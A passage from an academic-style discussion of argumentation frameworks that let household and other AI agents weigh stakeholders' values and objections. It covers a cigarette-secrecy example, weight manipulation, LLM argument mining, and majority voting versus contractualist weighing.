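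The framework borrows limits and weights from Wallner and colleagues but puts everyone's reasons into one graph. Each argument for or against an action normally rests on one reason, which belongs to one person and concerns one value. The argument's weight is the weight that person gives the reason. Arguments for and against the action attack each other, and an attack fails if the attacker weighs less than its target.

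In the paper's example, a household agent knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. It is talking to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner, and must decide whether to tell that person. Each person's limit is 2 for both values.

| Weight of the information | Smoker | Partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy weight is below the limit, so it does not count. The smoker's autonomy weight is high enough to count, but it supports no argument because the rule about autonomy covers only the person who would receive the information. This leaves the smoker's privacy objection, with a weight of 3, and the partner's claim to make better-informed choices, with a weight of 2. The objection defeats the claim, so the agent keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented to disclosure, another rule would have disabled the privacy objection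 regardless of its weight.

The number of people on each side makes no difference. Suppose two adult children also live in the house and have autonomy claims of 2 each. Three claims with a combined weight of 6 then favor telling, but no single claim reaches 3, so the agent still keeps the secret.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that members can manipulate the result by misreporting their weights. If the scale goes up to 4, the partner can win by claiming 4. If it stops at 3, the partner can claim 3, so that both attacks succeed and the grounded extension contains neither verdict. Once everybody claims the maximum, the weights carry no information. They suggest that in practice designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from context. That makes exaggeration harder, but it lets the designers decide whose objection is strongest.

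The method has a problem even when members report their weights honestly, because it assumes that one person's 3 means more than another person's 2. A value ranking does not contain this information, so the three-member example does not settle which objection is strongest. Members 1 and 2 accept a, and member 3 rejects it. To decide whether to act on a, the group would need to know whether member 3's objection outweighs the stronger of the other two members' reasons.

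There is also no precise account yet of how strong an objection must be before someone can reasonably reject a principle. The framework also does not evaluate sequences of actions. An agent could override the same person every time because someone else's objection was slightly stronger, and it would break none of the framework's rules even if the total burden on that person became large.

### What the agent has to be given

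All these systems need a lot of information to reach a verdict, starting with the arguments. One missing argument can change the result, and the students who judged the insulin case easily thought of considerations that were missing from the model. The Jiminy advisor can handle only the sensitive situations that its stakeholders foresaw, although the stakeholders can amend their norms later.

Language models could help by finding arguments in what people write. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) calls this task notoriously difficult and says it has no robust solution so far, but that language models should open up new approaches. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) presents one such approach, which turns a text into a graph of arguments without cycles. Such a graph cannot contain two arguments that attack each other, as the arguments about money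 and health do in the diesel debate, so it could leave out the conflicts that a value ranking is supposed to settle.

The next requirement is agreement about which values the arguments promote. A value-based framework gives each argument one value, but an argument in ordinary language often promotes several. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) includes a short argument for confronting a friend who eats your food and uses your things without asking. The language model GPT-4o extracted four values from it: personal autonomy and respect for personal space, for boundaries and for property. Choosing just one of these may change which attacks succeed.

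*The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) had three language models independently assign values to the options in moral dilemmas, and used their consensus to reduce the bias of any single model. It also required the two options in each dilemma to have different values. This is convenient for an experiment, but people often disagree about what serves a single value. Three models may also agree on an assignment that the group's members would reject, so an agent should still check its assignments with them.

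Somebody also has to choose the values on the list. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a study of language models that debate moral dilemmas, started from a taxonomy of more than 260 values. A panel of five judges, made up of researchers and language models, kept the 110 values that at least four of them considered moral. Trial runs on 100 dilemmas and some merging then reduced the list to 48. Under the Borda rule, including or excluding a value can affect a verdict even when no conflict involves that value.

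Even a single tag can decide the outcome, as in an example from an earlier version of the Jiminy advisor. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) imagine a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The argument for calling the police promotes legality and health. The arguments against calling them promote responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers and also health. The home's designers have ranked legality first, the good of consumers second to last and health last.

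The paper offers two ways to compare these sets of values. With this ranking, the first amounts to comparing the highest value on each side. Legality wins, so the home calls the police. The second amounts to comparing the lowest value on each side, which is health for both, so the options tie. But under the second comparison, the parents would win if a reason were removed from their side. If their norm about smoking did not have the tag "health", their lowest value would be the good of consumers, which outranks health, and the home would not call the police.

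The agent also needs the members' rankings or weights, which may change between cases, as some students' did in the experiment on illegally obtained evidence. A device that asks for rankings only once, at setup, may later apply them to situations its users never had in mind. Asking again before every decision would be tiresome, but the device could ask before decisions that are serious or hard to reverse.

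Another question is whose views count. In the smart-speaker example, the manufacturer has a say over recordings of the household, but visitors whose voices the device picks up do not. Under Scanlon's approach, the experts on the diesel panel could not object on behalf of the artisans, because objections have to be personal. The artisans and the people who breathe the polluted air would have to raise their own, or someone would have to work out what objections they could raise.

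Designers can use language models to speak for people who are absent. *OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a user debates a policy with simulated stakeholders, experts and devil's advocates. The user chooses the participants, and each simulated stakeholder has three to five value commitments. A language model generates arguments for the participants and gives each argument an initial strength between 0 and 1. A moral argument's initial strength depends on how well it fits the participant's commitments. The system also turns the user's messages into arguments, and the user confirms what each one attacks or supports. A fixed formula then computes the policy claim's strength after all the attacks and support.

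The formula is open to inspection, but some of its inputs come from the model, and Vasileiou and colleagues warn that the arguments reflect the model's biases. The formulas they use guarantee that a user's intervention moves the verdict in the direction the user intends. This makes the system easy to contest, but users who keep adding arguments, or invite only like-minded participants, may be able to get the answer they want. The paper does not test the system on people. Vasileiou and colleagues contrast their system with the Habermas Machine, a language-model mediator that Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. It helped citizens find common ground on divisive questions by combining their views into a group statement, but it did not expose the reasoning behind the statement.

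Finally, the agent needs a rule for ties. The value filter, the contractualist framework and *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) all use the grounded extension, which leaves ties unresolved and, as Liao and colleagues note, easily produces empty recommendations. If their advisor still faces a conflict after the fourth stage, Liao and colleagues suggest leaving the agent free to choose, or giving it as much of the advice as is consistent. A car in traffic cannot wait for a better answer, so its designers have to choose a default beforehand, and any default, including doing nothing, favours somebody.

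### Counting heads or weighing objections

There is a good case for majority voting, although Marcos-Vidal and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both reject it. Voting doesn't require measuring how much a decision matters to each person. Nobody gets an extra vote by claiming to care more, and every member counts the same. Most answers in the experiment with committee stories also favoured the most popular verdict, though the alternative there was to remain undecided rather than to weigh objections. The number of people on each side also seems to matter in itself. In the extended cigarette case, three people lose something for the sake of one, and the difference between weights of 3 and 2 may be smaller than the error in estimating them.

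The case for weighing objections is that people can have very different amounts at stake. If three people jointly own the car, and they and the pedestrian each vote for their own interest, the vote is three to one for running over the pedestrian. In Scanlon's best-known example, a man is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that one should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

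The designers of an artificial agent often have to decide whether a household is one stakeholder or four. Splitting it up gives it more votes but doesn't make any objection stronger, which is another advantage of weighing objections over counting votes. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people trust both humans and robots more when they reason in a contractualist way than when they follow utilitarian or strictly rule-based ethics.

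The two approaches can be combined. Scanlon accepts that numbers may decide between equally strong claims, and an agent could use a vote to break such ties. How often ties arose would depend on how finely the agent measured the objections. If it distinguished only minor objections from serious ones, the pedestrian would still prevail over any number of car owners. But the objections in the cigarette case might all count as minor, and the household would then vote three to one to reveal the secret that the agent would keep under the original weights.
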